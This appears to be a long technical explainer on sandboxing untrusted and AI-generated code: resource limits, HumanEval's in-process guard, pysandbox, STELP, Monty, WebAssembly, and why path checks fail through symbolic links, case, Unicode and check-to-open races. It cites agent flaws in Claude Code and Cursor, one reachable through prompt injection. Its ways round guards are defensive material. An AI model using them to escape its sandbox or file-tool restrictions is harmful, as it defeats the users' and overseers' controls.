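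The group can exceed its CPU time limit between two readings. With a quota of four cores and a reading every 0.1 seconds, the excess is about 0.4 CPU seconds. It is larger if a busy machine delays a reading, but the harness can still reject the answer afterwards because the final CPU total includes the excess.

### What the memory cap can miss

Heo states that a group's memory use can temporarily exceed `memory.max` in some cases. He also calls memory tracking "not completely water-tight", although it covers all major uses, including the programs' own data, cached files, network buffers and some of the kernel's records about files.

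When groups share memory, such as a library that two runs both read, the kernel counts each part toward the group that first brought it into memory, so one run may appear to use more than the other. By default, the kernel also leaves memory from its separate pool of very large pages out of a group's total.

The kernel lets an administrator set memory caps that add up to more than the machine has. Sixteen parallel runs capped at 512 MiB each can fill an 8 GiB machine, leaving nothing for the harness or the kernel. It is safer to run fewer answers at once and keep some memory in reserve for the rest of the system and for runs that briefly exceed their caps.

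### Measuring a whole run

Control groups also make a grader's measurements more accurate. Beyer and his co-authors, who built the benchmarking tool BenchExec, argue that reliable measurement on Linux requires control groups and namespaces because the usual methods miss child processes.

The kernel adds a child's CPU time to its parent's total only after the child has ended and the parent has waited for it. If the parent exits first, a harness that relies on this total misses the child's work. At the 2013 International Competition on Software Verification, one verifier ran several strategies and did not wait for all its subprocesses, so its recorded CPU time was far too low. The organisers discovered this only by chance. The verifier needed a patch, and they had to rerun the benchmarks.

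Memory is harder to measure. A harness that checks each process periodically can miss a short peak or a process that exits before it is checked. Adding up the memory use of each process also counts shared memory repeatedly. If 64 processes share a 10 MiB library, the sum includes 640 MiB for it, while a control group counts the 10 MiB once.

Beyer and colleagues assume that the programs they measure are not written to sabotage the measurement. Their examples therefore come from non-malicious programs, but untrusted code could exploit the same gaps on purpose.

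The harness can also use a group's records to find out why a run failed. The `oom_kill` entry in `memory.events` counts the processes that the kernel killed for lack of memory, so the harness can distinguish a memory failure from other uses of SIGKILL. On recent kernels, `memory.peak` gives the group's highest memory use. The harness should read these files before it removes the group. It should also create a new group for each run so that cached data from one run does not count against the next.

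Other runs on the same hardware can affect a program's CPU time, even when that time is measured accurately. In one of BenchExec's experiments, a verifier needed 16 hours of CPU time for 2,414 programs when two parallel runs used separate physical cores. When they shared a core, it needed 25 hours, an increase of 53%. With eight runs on separate cores of one processor, CPU time was 22% higher than with a single run, because the cores competed for cache and memory access. These figures apply to one machine and one verifier, but anyone running a grader with tight CPU limits should check for the same effect before running answers in parallel. *Reliable Benchmarking*, a talk by Wendler, Beyer and Löwe (2026), still lists parallel runs among the difficulties that matter for such tools.

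### Disk space and numbers of files

Control groups can limit how fast processes read and write a disk, but not how much space their files take up. RLIMIT_FSIZE limits only the size of each individual file.

Many file systems have a fixed number of inodes, the records that describe individual files. A program that creates millions of empty files can use them all, and then nobody can create a file even though the disk has free space.

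A disk quota can cap both the disk space a user takes up and the number of files. The administrator sets a maximum number of blocks (units of disk space) and inodes (one for each file or directory), and the kernel refuses requests that would exceed either. In most cases, Mareš and Blackham recommend a quota over a limit on the size of individual files. The file system must support quotas, and each run needs its own user ID, since two runs under one ID would share an allowance. The quota covers only the file system on which the administrator sets it, so if the code can also write to a temporary directory on another file system, that file system needs a limit too.

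Alternatively, the harness can give each run its own small file system, such as a tmpfs, which keeps files in memory. The harness can limit the size and number of inodes when it mounts the tmpfs. A 64 MiB tmpfs with 1,000 inodes is quick to create and easy to remove. Its contents count towards the group's 512 MiB memory limit, so a program that fills it has only 448 MiB left. The files stay in memory after the processes die, until the harness deletes them or removes the file system.

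Beyer and his co-authors advised against such RAM disks on benchmarking machines because memory measurements and limits would not cover them. According to Heo's documentation, the newer version of control groups counts tmpfs toward a group's memory use. If memory is scarce, the harness can mount a fixed-size disk image instead.

### Windows and macOS

The Windows counterpart of a control group is a job object. A harness can put a process in a job, and the process's children normally join the same job unless the job's settings allow them to leave. The job can cap the total memory and number of its processes, and the harness can end them all with one call. A job can also limit total CPU time, but the limit counts only time spent in the programs' own code, not the kernel's work for them.

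macOS has process groups and sessions but no public equivalent of control groups. A harness there can run each answer under a separate user ID and kill everything under that ID afterwards, but it cannot give the set a common memory cap.

Control groups, job objects and disk quotas all limit quantities. None of them restricts which files the code may read.

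## Can a guard inside the interpreter hold the code it runs?

A check on untrusted code can run in the same process as the code, in another process, or in the kernel. A process can change anything in its own memory, including a check stored there. It can't write to the kernel's memory and normally can't write to another process's, so a check is out of its reach only in the kernel or in a separate process with its own user ID.

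The kernel enforces resource limits and control groups, and the harness enforces its wall-clock deadline from outside. Many harnesses also add a check inside the interpreter because this takes a few lines of Python and no special privileges. The interpreter also has information the kernel lacks. *Threadbox* (2025), which describes a tool for sandboxing parts of a program, explains that functions exist only for the interpreter or compiler, while the smallest unit the kernel can restrict is a thread. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, uses an operating-system sandbox to limit what the agent's process can reach and a guard inside Python to measure what that process computes.

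### HumanEval's reliability_guard

For each answer, HumanEval's `execution.py` starts a child process, moves it to a temporary directory and calls `reliability_guard`. It then runs the answer and its tests in the same process. The guard limits address space, data and (except on macOS) stack size only if the caller passes a limit in bytes. HumanEval's own call passes none, so by default there is no memory limit. The guard then replaces some Python functions with `None`, so that calling one raises an ordinary error.

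| Part of Python | What the guard disables |
|---|---|
| `os` | 26 functions, including those that delete, rename or truncate files, change permissions, and start or kill processes |
| `shutil` | Deleting directory trees, moving files and changing their owner |
| `subprocess` | `Popen`, which starts other programs |
| Built-in functions | `exit`, `quit` and `help` |
| Imports | `resource`, `psutil`, `joblib`, `ipdb` and `tkinter` |

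According to its description, the function is meant to disable destructive functions and stop generated code from interfering with the test, for example by deleting files or killing other processes. According to a comment in the file, overtly malicious answers are highly unlikely, but a model may write destructive code because it lacks capability or alignment. The description also includes the warning that the function "is NOT a security sandbox" and refers readers to the paper for the real one. For that sandbox, Chen and colleagues used gVisor, a program that stands between a container and the host's kernel, and firewall rules that blocked all connections except those needed to control the experiment.

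The guard prevents some accidents. A faulty cleanup routine that calls `shutil.rmtree` gets an error instead of deleting a directory. But the guard doesn't block Python's `open` function, so a script with a mistyped filename can still overwrite a good file. The guard can also break harmless code, because Python's function for turning a relative path into an absolute one calls `os.getcwd`, which the guard has removed.

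HumanEval's two timers show why it matters where a check runs. The first is an alarm inside the child process that raises an exception when time is up. An answer that catches every exception and carries on can accidentally ignore the timeout. The second timer is in the parent process, which waits one second longer and then kills the child, however the answer handles exceptions. The child also records its own verdict, so the answer could tamper with the result.

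Other projects have copied the guard, including evaluation code from All Hands AI, the developer of the coding agent OpenHands; *code_eval / execute.py*, part of a metric on Hugging Face; and *effibench-leaderboard / execution.py*, part of a leaderboard for efficient code. All three copies keep the warning.

### Why removing functions does not work

Setting `os.rmdir` to `None` removes one name for the function, but the function stays in memory as long as anything else refers to it. HumanEval's harness relies on this. Before calling the guard, it saves three of the functions that the guard disables under other names, and it restores them afterwards so that it can delete the temporary directory.

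Python objects are full of such references. A value refers to its type, a function refers to the variables of the module that defined it, and an error carries a record of the calls that led to it. Code that follows these references can reach objects the guard is supposed to hide. To prevent this, the guard's author would have to find every chain of references in the language and its libraries, including those that later versions add.

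A Python-level guard also can't intercept system calls that native code (code compiled to the processor's own instructions) makes directly. Python's `os` functions are thin wrappers around native code that makes these calls, but other native code in the process, such as an extension package written in C, can make the same calls without using `os`.

Python 2 had an official restricted mode. According to Python's *Restricted Execution*, a supervising program could replace the `open` function available to untrusted code, for example with a version that refused to write. The interpreter checked which object held a piece of code's built-in functions to determine whether that code was restricted. Python 3 does not have this mode.

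The best-documented later attempt is pysandbox, which hid sensitive parts of Python from untrusted code. Its author, the CPython developer Stinner, abandoned it after three years and explained why in *The pysandbox project is broken* (2013). In 2010, three months after the first release, someone found that untrusted code could alter the dictionary that held the built-in functions. Stinner blocked the dictionary operations that allowed this, but another operation turned out to have the same effect. In 2013 a security challenge exposed two more vulnerabilities in less than a day. One let untrusted code read files through the error messages of a function with no obvious connection to files. The other let it reach the variables of trusted code through an error record.

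Stinner fixed both, but the first convinced him that the design could not work. Blocking the functions that open files was not enough if unrelated functions could read them indirectly. Any bug in the interpreter could be an escape, and just two directories of Python 3.4 held more than 126,000 lines of C. *Challenge* (D'Aprano, 2016) quotes a message in which he made the same argument, saying that giving untrusted code only text strings still exposes about 20,000 lines of C.

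The protections also stopped untrusted code from deleting dictionary entries and the host from passing arbitrary objects to that code. Stinner therefore considered pysandbox impractical for anything more complex than evaluating `1+(2*3)`.

He concluded that the whole Python process has to run inside an external sandbox. Coghlan (2013), replying under the same title, trusted only platform-level mechanisms and thought that even Lua, a much smaller language, was hard to secure inside a process.

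PyPy, an alternative Python interpreter, offers a version that puts the check in another process. Untrusted code runs in a subprocess that performs no input or output itself, but sends each request through a pipe to an outer program, which can allow it, refuse it or answer it differently. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) describes a grader that puts its checks in the kernel, with a list of permitted system calls and an unprivileged user ID. Guards inside Python remain common. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, filters the names available to the code, but recommends running the code in a Docker container in production.

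### Scanning the source first

A harness can also inspect a program's source before running it. *CodeV* (2025), which trains models to reason about images by writing Python, scans each program for operations that delete, move or rename files, and blocks the program if it finds one. The scan can run in the harness, where the program can't alter it, but it can miss operations because it checks the source text rather than what the program does when it runs. A program can keep a banned name out of its source by assembling the name at run time or by reaching the function through another object.

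Scans also reject harmless programs. A simple search for `remove` would flag `numbers.remove(3)`, which only takes an item out of a list.

Meta's CodeShield scans code using text patterns and rules about the code's meaning. Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues report in *STELP* (2026) that it blocked 68% of unsafe programs and allowed 93% of safe ones in a test. Cohen and Fogel argue in *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) that a list of forbidden constructs can never be complete, because languages keep gaining new ones. They recommend listing the permitted constructs instead.

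### STELP and permitted subsets of Python

STELP uses such a list. It parses a program into a syntax tree, which represents the structure of its statements and expressions, and compares the tree with a configuration that names the permitted grammar, packages and functions. If the program passes, STELP executes it statement by statement, adding controls such as timeouts and a maximum depth for nested loops. A separate service runs calls to outside tools in isolation.

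Shinde and colleagues tested STELP on the 164 HumanEval solutions and 470 unsafe variants that a language model had produced and people had reviewed. STELP blocked every unsafe program and allowed 161 of the 164 safe ones (98.1%). These results are weak evidence that it would stop an attacker. The researchers wrote the configuration to permit the benchmark's own safe programs, which made almost anything else easy to detect, and most blocks were for calls or imports that were not on the list. Some of the "unsafe" programs contained ordinary bugs, such as writing past the end of a list, which Python already stops with an error. The model was prompted to produce general weaknesses in code, and the paper reports no test in which people tried to break STELP itself.

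The median delay compared with ordinary Python was 0.19 milliseconds across 262 programs, but the longest was 520 milliseconds. The output was correct for all 361 programs that fitted the configuration.

The drawback is that code can't use the parts of Python that the configuration leaves out, and these can be substantial. In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026), the code of an agent that answers questions about medicines may not contain `while` loops, `with` blocks or class definitions, and may use only the modules `json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics`.

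Both systems still run the approved program on the ordinary Python interpreter, so one permitted object with an unexpected link to something off the list can let code get around the restrictions. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* acknowledges that code within its subset could in principle reach the host process through Python's objects, and adds a proxy that blocks access to the attributes involved. Shinde and colleagues recommend using STELP as one layer of a broader defence.

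### Monty, an interpreter without host operations

According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, the company's Python interpreter, Monty, has no built-in operations for reading files or environment variables, opening network connections or starting processes. By default, untrusted code can read the clock and draw random numbers, but the host can turn off both. The host must provide any other access to the world outside the interpreter.

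Pydantic's example is a function called `get_price`, which looks up a product's price. The untrusted code consists of one expression, `get_price('B2') * 2`:

1. Monty reaches the name `get_price`, which it does not define, and finds it among the functions that the host has supplied.
2. It suspends the untrusted code and passes the argument `'B2'` to the host.
3. The host runs the real function, with the host's full authority, and returns 12.0.
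4. Monty resumes the untrusted code, which doubles the price and returns 24.0.

The same mechanism handles files. If the code tries to open one, Monty suspends it and passes a description of the request to a component outside the interpreter, which decides what to do. The request fails if the host has provided neither a directory nor a handler.

Monty does not run native code, so it cannot support NumPy or any other package that depends on compiled extensions. The code can import only modules that Monty implements, modules that the host supplies, and Python source files that it is allowed to read.

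The interpreter still shares a process with the code it runs, so the guarantee depends on Monty having no serious bugs. As a further safeguard, Pydantic's Python library runs Monty in a worker subprocess with an empty environment, and the host treats every message from the worker as untrusted input. By default, a worker serves 1,000 sessions before the host replaces it, so an attacker who took over a worker could see its later sessions. Pydantic advises using a new worker for each session if the users do not trust each other. The worker has no container or system-call filter around it, so an attacker who broke out of the interpreter would have whatever access the worker's user ID has.

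Monty also needs limits set outside the interpreter to supplement its own. Pydantic's *Resource limits* says that the memory limit counts the bytes the worker requests from its allocator, but misses thread stacks and some other memory. It suggests `ulimit` or a control group for a firm bound on the process. Monty checks the time only at intervals, usually every 256 instructions, and some built-in operations run to the end without a check. The host can set a wall-clock deadline to stop these operations, but local workers have none by default.

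### WebAssembly and WASI

WebAssembly applies a similar principle to compiled programs. It is an instruction format that an engine, such as the one in a web browser, translates for the machine it runs on. A WebAssembly program, called a module, has its own block of memory, and the engine keeps the module's reads and writes inside that block. The format has no instruction for making a system call, so a module can affect the outside only by calling functions that the host has supplied. WASI is a standard set of such functions for files, clocks and random numbers, among other things. Under WASI, a module can open files only in directories that the host has granted.

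*A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes WebAssembly engines as deterministic and memory-safe environments for untrusted agent code. But results can still vary if the host supplies a clock or random numbers. Memory safety here means that the engine protects the host from the module, and a faulty C program can still overwrite its own data within the module's memory.

Developers have to compile a program and all its libraries to WebAssembly before it will run. CPython compiled this way can run Python code, but packages with native code need their own WebAssembly builds, and programs that start other processes do not work under WASI.

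WebAssembly sets no limit on running time, so the engine or a surrounding process has to stop an endless loop. Pydantic offers a WebAssembly build of Monty that runs in a worker thread instead of a subprocess, but warns that the host can still be affected if the JavaScript engine crashes or the process runs out of memory.

### The functions that the host supplies

With Monty and WebAssembly, much of the risk moves to the trusted code that performs operations for the sandbox. *Retaining Sandbox Containment Despite Bugs in Privileged Memory-Safe Code* (Cappos, Dadgar and colleagues) identifies the same weakness in the standard libraries of language sandboxes. These libraries are hard to secure because they often have to perform low-level operations that the sandbox forbids to untrusted code.

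`get_price` is a safe function to supply because it can only return a price from a fixed table. Pydantic warns that a host function that reads any path it is given gives the code unrestricted read access to the host's files, however secure the interpreter is. Such a function has to check the path before opening the file.

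## Why does checking a path fail to keep file access inside a directory?

An AI coding agent might have a tool that writes text to a file, with the model supplying both the text and the path. The user wants the tool to write only inside `/work`. File permissions won't enforce this, because the tool is a trusted program that runs as the user and can open any file the user can. The tool's author therefore adds a path check, which tests whether the path is inside `/work` before the tool opens the file.

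The check examines the path as text, but the kernel separately resolves the path to a file when the tool opens it. That file can be outside the directory even though the check passed, because the check may parse the path incorrectly, the directory may contain links that the text does not show, or the file system may change between the check and the opening of the file.

### How the kernel finds a file

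According to the Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel resolves a path one component at a time, where a component is the text between two slashes. For `/work/drafts/notes.txt` it takes these steps:

1. The path begins with a slash, so the kernel starts at the process's root directory. Without the slash, it would normally start at the process's current working directory.
2. It looks up `work` in the root directory and then `drafts` in `work`. The process needs search permission on each directory that the kernel searches, and both names must belong to directories or to symbolic links that lead to directories.
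3. It looks up `notes.txt` in `drafts`. This last component doesn't have to be a directory, and it may not exist yet, because the process may be about to create it.

A symbolic link is a file that holds another path. When the kernel finds a link partway along a path, it resolves the link's path first and continues from the directory it reaches. It resolves the link's path from the root directory if that path begins with a slash, and otherwise from the directory that contains the link. One link can lead to another, and Linux returns an error if resolving a single path requires following more than 40 links. If the path ends in a link, an ordinary call to open a file follows it. `stat` also follows the link and reports on the file it points to, while `lstat` reports on the link itself.

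The component `..` means the parent of the directory the kernel has reached so far. If a link has taken the kernel to `/srv/sets`, `..` leads to `/srv`, wherever the link itself was. In the root directory, `..` leads back to the root directory.

At no point does the kernel compare the path with `/work`. A path check is a prediction of where the kernel will end up.

### Text that only seems to stay inside

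Suppose the machine holds these three files:

```
/home/ana/keys.txt
/work/notes.txt
/work-old/plan.txt
```

The tool joins each request to `/work` and tests how the result begins:

```python
full = os.path.join("/work", request)
if not full.startswith("/work"):
    raise PermissionError(request)
```

| Request | Text after joining | Result of the check | File the kernel would open |
|---|---|---|---|
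| `notes.txt` | `/work/notes.txt` | Accepted | `/work/notes.txt` |
| `../home/ana/keys.txt` | `/work/../home/ana/keys.txt` | Accepted | `/home/ana/keys.txt` |
| `/work-old/plan.txt` | `/work-old/plan.txt` | Accepted | `/work-old/plan.txt` |
| `/home/ana/keys.txt` | `/home/ana/keys.txt` | Refused | `/home/ana/keys.txt` |

The second request gets through because its text begins with `/work`, although the kernel leaves that directory at the next component. An author who knows about this problem might look for `..` in the request and drop the test on the result:

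```python
if ".." in request.split("/"):
    raise PermissionError(request)
full = os.path.join("/work", request)
```

This version accepts `/home/ana/keys.txt`, which the first version refused. According to Python's `os.path` documentation, `join` discards everything before an absolute path, so `/work` disappears from the result. The code relies on `join` to keep every request under `/work`, but `join` adds `/work` only to relative paths.

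Refusing absolute paths as well solves this on Linux but not on Windows, where a path can be neither fully absolute nor relative to the current directory. For example, `\temp\plan.txt` starts at the top of the current drive. Python's `isabs` has returned False for it since version 3.13, yet joining it to `C:\work` gives `C:\temp\plan.txt`. Joining a path on another drive also discards everything before it. In *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, a post on the Go programming language's blog, Neil (2025) writes that some Windows names refer to devices whatever directory precedes them. A program that tries to create a file named `CONOUT$` in a trusted directory and write to it prints to the console instead.

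The request for `/work-old/plan.txt` exposes a different mistake. `startswith` compares characters, and the first five characters of `/work-old` are `/work`. Python's `commonprefix` function has the same problem, and Python warns that its algorithm is "not secure" for finding a common path. `commonpath` compares whole components, so it treats `work` and `work-old` as different names. It doesn't interpret `..`, however, so the program has to do that first:

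```python
full = os.path.normpath(os.path.join("/work", request))
if os.path.commonpath(["/work", full]) != "/work":
    raise PermissionError(request)
```

`normpath` removes each `..` together with the component before it. This version gives the right answer for all four requests in the table.

The prefix mistake appeared in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to OSV's *GHSA-pmw4-pwvc-3hx2* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-54794, Claude Code matched path prefixes instead of comparing canonical paths (paths with every link and `..` already resolved). An attacker could use the flaw to reach files outside the current working directory, but needed a way to put untrusted content into the model's context and a second directory, either already present or one they could create, whose name began with the working directory's name. Version 0.2.111 fixed the flaw, and Anthropic has since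 forced every version before 1.0.24 to update. The Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), lists a severity of 7.7 out of 10 under the current scoring system and 9.1 under the previous one.

### Letter case and Unicode

Two different pieces of text can also name the same file. Suppose the tool may write anywhere in `/work` except to a settings file:

```python
if full == "/work/.settings":
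    raise PermissionError(full)
```

On Linux, `/work/.Settings` is normally a different file from `/work/.settings`. Windows and macOS file systems usually ignore letter case when they look up a name, so a request to write `.Settings` passes the check and overwrites `.settings`.

According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59944*, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, protected sensitive files with case-sensitive checks in versions up to 1.6.23. On file systems that ignore case, an attacker could use prompt injection to change those files and so run code on the machine. Version 1.7 fixed the flaw. The security company Lakera reports that Cursor now normalises paths and ignores case when comparing them.

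Ignoring case everywhere would cause the opposite error. On Linux, `/Work` and `/work` can be two directories, and a check that ignores case would accept files in either. The right comparison depends on the file system that holds the file. Python's `normcase` function doesn't account for this, because it lowercases paths on Windows and leaves them unchanged on every other system, including macOS.

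Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, creates a similar problem. It allows "é" to be either one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent:

```python
"caf\u00e9" == "cafe\u0301"    # False
```

Unicode can encode "café" in two ways that look identical on screen. The usual macOS file system treats them as the same name, while most Linux file systems treat them as two. On a Mac, a rule that blocks only one encoding therefore doesn't block the other, which opens the same file. *Safe Path Handling*, by the security tool vendor Snyk, lists Unicode normalisation and URL encoding among the things that simple string checks miss. If a program checks a path before decoding it, `%2e%2e` passes a check for `..` and is then decoded to `..`.

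These mistakes are most dangerous when a check relies on a list of forbidden files, because it grants access if it doesn't recognise an alternative spelling of a listed file, and nobody may notice. Failing to recognise an alternative spelling of `/work` only blocks a harmless request, which somebody will complain about. For files that already exist, it's safer to compare identities than names. Python's `samefile` compares the device number and the inode number, which together identify a file whatever its name. It raises an error if either file is missing, so it can't protect a settings file that doesn't exist yet.

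### Links that lead out

The corrected text check above still fails if `/work` contains a symbolic link to a directory outside:

```
/home/ana/keys.txt
/work/notes.txt
/work/out -> /home/ana
```

For the request `out/keys.txt`, `full` is `/work/out/keys.txt`. The check accepts it because the request contains no `..` and is not an absolute path, and the first component of `full` is exactly `work`. But when the kernel follows the path, it finds that `out` is a link to `/home/ana`, starts again at the root directory, and opens `/home/ana/keys.txt`.

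Code that can write only inside `/work` can still create this link. A process needs write permission on the directory that will contain the link, but no permission on the target, which doesn't have to exist. If the code's user ID has no access to `keys.txt`, the code cannot open the file through the link. The tool can, because it has the user's permissions. Other trusted programs that read or write files for the code can be exploited in the same way.

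A directory can also contain links that no running code created, because Git repositories and archives can include them. Neil describes an unpacking program that extracts a symbolic link and then a second file whose path goes through that link, which places the file outside the destination directory.

Links can also defeat a list of forbidden files, because a link inside the allowed area can point to a file on the list. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has entries for two such flaws in Claude Code. NVD's *CVE-2025-59829 Detail* (2025) explains that versions below 1.0.120 did not account for symbolic links when they checked the user's deny rules, so the agent could access a denied file if it could reach a link to it. Version 1.0.120 fixed this.

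Four months later, NVD's *CVE-2026-25724 Detail* (2026) described a flaw with almost the same cause. Before version 2.1.7, Claude Code did not strictly enforce deny rules when it reached files through symbolic links. GitHub scored both flaws 2.3 out of 10, a low severity. The recurrence suggests that it's hard to find every place where a program compares an unresolved path with a rule.

### Resolving the links before comparing

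The usual repair is to canonicalise the path, which means to replace it with an equivalent absolute path that contains no links and no `..`. In Python, `realpath` does this by following the links much as the kernel would:

```python
base = os.path.realpath("/work")
real = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(base, request))
if os.path.commonpath([base, real]) != base:
    raise PermissionError(request)
```

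For `out/keys.txt`, `real` is `/home/ana/keys.txt`, and the check refuses it. A link that leads from one place in `/work` to another still works.

A harness needs to resolve links in the allowed directory's path as well as in the requested path. On macOS, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`. If a harness compares the unresolved `/tmp/run1` with resolved paths that begin with `/private/tmp/run1`, it refuses every file.

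The order of the steps matters too. `normpath` works only on text, and Python warns that it can change the meaning of a path that contains links. Suppose `/work/data` is a link to `/srv/sets/2026`, and the request is `data/../index.txt`:

- `normpath` cancels `data` against `..` and returns `/work/index.txt`.
- The kernel follows the link to `/srv/sets/2026`, moves up to `/srv/sets` and opens `/srv/sets/index.txt`.

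If a program calls `normpath` before `realpath`, `normpath` removes the link from the path before `realpath` can follow it. The program then approves `/work/index.txt`, but if it opens the path from the original request, it gets the file reached through the link. `abspath` has the same effect because it calls `normpath`. According to Neil, opening `a/../b` on Unix follows any link at `a`, while Windows opens `b` even if `a` does not exist.

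Canonicalising a path reveals symbolic links, but not hard links or bind mounts. A hard link is a second directory entry for the same file and has no target path to follow, so the canonical path of a hard link in `/work` stays in `/work`, even if the file's other entry is elsewhere. A bind mount makes an existing directory appear at a second place in the tree. Neil leaves bind mounts out of the threat model for Go's file functions because creating them requires root privileges, whereas an ordinary user can create symbolic links.

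### When canonicalising fails

A program that reads a file can insist that the file exists. A program that writes often has to create the file, and then there may be nothing at the end of the path to resolve. Some functions for canonicalising report an error in this case, and the programmer has to decide what to do next. The following function makes a tempting choice:

```python
def canonical(path):
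    try:
        return os.path.realpath(path, strict=True)
    except OSError:
        return path
```

With `strict=True`, `realpath` raises an error if any part of the path is missing. The function then returns the path unchanged, on the assumption that a file that doesn't exist yet can't be a link to somewhere else. But a link can exist without its target:

```
/home/ana/              (contains no new.txt)
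/work/new.txt -> /home/ana/new.txt
```

For `/work/new.txt`, `realpath` follows the link, finds no file at its target and raises an error. The function then returns `/work/new.txt`, and the check approves it because it lies inside `/work`. When the tool opens the path for writing, the kernel follows the link and creates `new.txt` in `/home/ana`.

Cursor had this flaw until version 3.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, published in June 2026, says that the agent canonicalised the target of each write to check that it was in the workspace. If canonicalising failed, because the target did not exist or the path was not readable, the agent used the original path and wrote the file without asking for approval. It could therefore write anywhere the user could, which made it possible to run code outside the sandbox. GitHub scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10, compared with 2.3 for the deny-rule flaws,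 which exposed only files that a link already pointed to.

In each case, the error means that the program could not determine where the path leads. The safe response is to refuse the request, but a tool that did this for every missing file could never create new files. It has to distinguish a file that simply doesn't exist from a path that it failed to resolve.

By default, without `strict`, Python's `realpath` does not make this distinction. It resolves the path up to the first component that is missing or causes an error, and appends the rest unchanged. For the tree above this gives the right answer, `/home/ana/new.txt`, because the function follows the link before it finds that the target is missing. After other errors, such as "access denied", the appended part may still contain links.

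Python 3.14 added `strict=os.path.ALLOW_MISSING`, which makes `realpath` accept missing files and directories but raise every other error. According to Python's documentation, the result contains no symbolic links. In earlier versions, a program can resolve the parent directory in strict mode, append the last component and refuse the request if that component is already a link. This assumes that the last component is an ordinary name, not `..`.

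Errors in `realpath` have affected Python's standard library. OSV's *CVE-2025-4517* (2025), "Arbitrary writes via tarfile realpath overflow", describes a flaw in `tarfile`, the module that unpacks tar archives. Extraction could write files outside the destination directory even with the module's `data` filter selected, which is supposed to prevent such writes.

### Changes between the check and the opening

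Suppose the program canonicalises correctly, refuses the request on any unexpected error and opens the resolved path instead of the original one:

```python
real = os.path.realpath("/work/out/report.txt")
if os.path.commonpath(["/work", real]) != "/work":
    raise PermissionError(real)
open(real, "w")
```

At first, `out` is an ordinary directory:

```
/home/ana/report.txt
/work/out/report.txt
```

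The check is correct at the moment it runs. But `real` is still only text, and `open` passes that text to the kernel, which resolves it again from the root directory. If another process can write to `/work`, events may happen in this order:

| Order | Trusted tool | Untrusted process | State of `/work/out` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resolves the path and finds no links | | A directory |
| 2 | Confirms that the path lies in `/work` | | A directory |
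| 3 | | Replaces `out` with a link to `/home/ana` | A link |
| 4 | Opens `/work/out/report.txt` | | A link |
| 5 | Writes to `/home/ana/report.txt` | | A link |

This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. In Neil's equivalent Go example, the program resolves all links, validates the resulting path and opens that same path, but an attacker puts a link into the path just before the last step.

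The tree can also change during canonicalisation, because `realpath` examines each component with separate system calls. The path it returns may therefore never have been correct at any single moment. Changes to the tree can even interfere with the kernel's own walk if the path contains `..`. Neil describes a path that goes down several directories and then up again. If somebody moves one of those directories to a higher level while the kernel is below it, each `..` leads to a different parent from the one the check assumed, and the walk can end outside the allowed directory.

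A second check just before `open` does not remove the race. It only moves the gap, because the directory can still change between the second check and the opening. An attacker who can't time the change precisely can simply keep switching `out` back and forth between a directory and a link. To take a simplified case, suppose that each lookup has an independent 1 in 2 chance of finding the link. With one check, an escape requires the check to find the directory and `open` to find the link, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. With ten checks, the probability falls to:

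(1/2)¹⁰ × 1/2 = 1/2,048

That may sound safe, but an attacker can try again. Over 10,000 requests, the probability of at least one escape is:

1 − (1 − 1/2,048)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

Real lookups are not independent of one another, so a successful attack may take many more or far fewer attempts than it would if they were. Extra checks change how long an attacker has to wait, and each one slows every legitimate request.

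Checking the path again after opening the file can also fail, because the untrusted process may have put the original directory back by then. The check then approves `/work/out/report.txt` while the tool holds `/home/ana/report.txt` open. Opening a file with mode `"w"` empties it immediately, so even a check that detects the problem comes too late to save the contents.

Snyk reports that its researchers found a vulnerability in NixOS, a Linux distribution, where races of this kind let an attacker keep write access to files that should have been unchangeable. That access was part of a chain that ended in higher privileges. In the Claude Code and Cursor flaws above, the checks gave the wrong answer even when nothing changed, so those flaws didn't depend on timing.

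The danger depends on who can change the directories along the path. Neil considers validating the text of a path sufficient when no attacker has access to the local file system, as with a web server that only receives file names from strangers. A grader can come close to that situation by killing every process in a run's control group before collecting the output files. Links that the code created earlier remain, so the grader still has to canonicalise paths, but no process from the run can change the tree between checking a path and opening it.

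A coding agent's file tool rarely has this option, because a development server or test watcher the agent started earlier may still be running in the same directory. The tool therefore has to check the path as part of opening the file, which it can do by opening files relative to a directory descriptor it already holds.

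## How can a program open a file without being misled?

A program can avoid a gap between checking a path and opening the file by having the kernel enforce the path restrictions while it resolves the path. If the kernel accepts the path, it returns a file descriptor. The program then reads and writes only through that descriptor, which keeps referring to the same file even if another process renames the file or replaces a directory above it.

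This protects trusted programs, such as an agent's file tool, that open files in a directory that untrusted code can change. It doesn't restrict the untrusted code itself, which can make an ordinary `open` call.

### One component at a time

`openat` is a version of `open` that takes a directory descriptor as well as a path. The kernel resolves a relative path from that directory, but ignores the descriptor if the path is absolute. It also follows `..` and symbolic links, so `openat` alone doesn't prevent a path from leading outside the directory.

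Adding the flag `O_NOFOLLOW` to an `open` call makes the call fail if the last component of the path is a symbolic link. Links in earlier components are still followed. If `/work/out` is a link to `/home/ana`, a request for `/work/out/keys.txt` still opens `/home/ana/keys.txt`, because `keys.txt` itself is not a link.

A program can protect every component by passing them to `openat` one at a time, so that each is the last component of its own call. Snyk recommends this walk. In Python it looks like this:

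```python
def open_beneath(root_fd, request, flags):
    parts = request.split("/")
    if any(p in ("", ".", "..") for p in parts):
        raise PermissionError(request)
    fd = os.dup(root_fd)
    try:
        for name in parts[:-1]:
            step = os.O_RDONLY | os.O_DIRECTORY | os.O_NOFOLLOW
            child = os.open(name, step, dir_fd=fd)
            os.close(fd)
            fd = child
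        return os.open(parts[-1], flags | os.O_NOFOLLOW, dir_fd=fd)
    finally:
        os.close(fd)
```

`root_fd` is a descriptor for `/work`, which the tool opens before any untrusted code starts. For `out/report.txt`, the function opens `out` and then looks for `report.txt` in that open directory. If another process replaces `out` with a link between those two steps, the function still looks in the original directory. The function also refuses empty components, so it rejects absolute paths and paths with a trailing slash, which have an empty component at the start or end.

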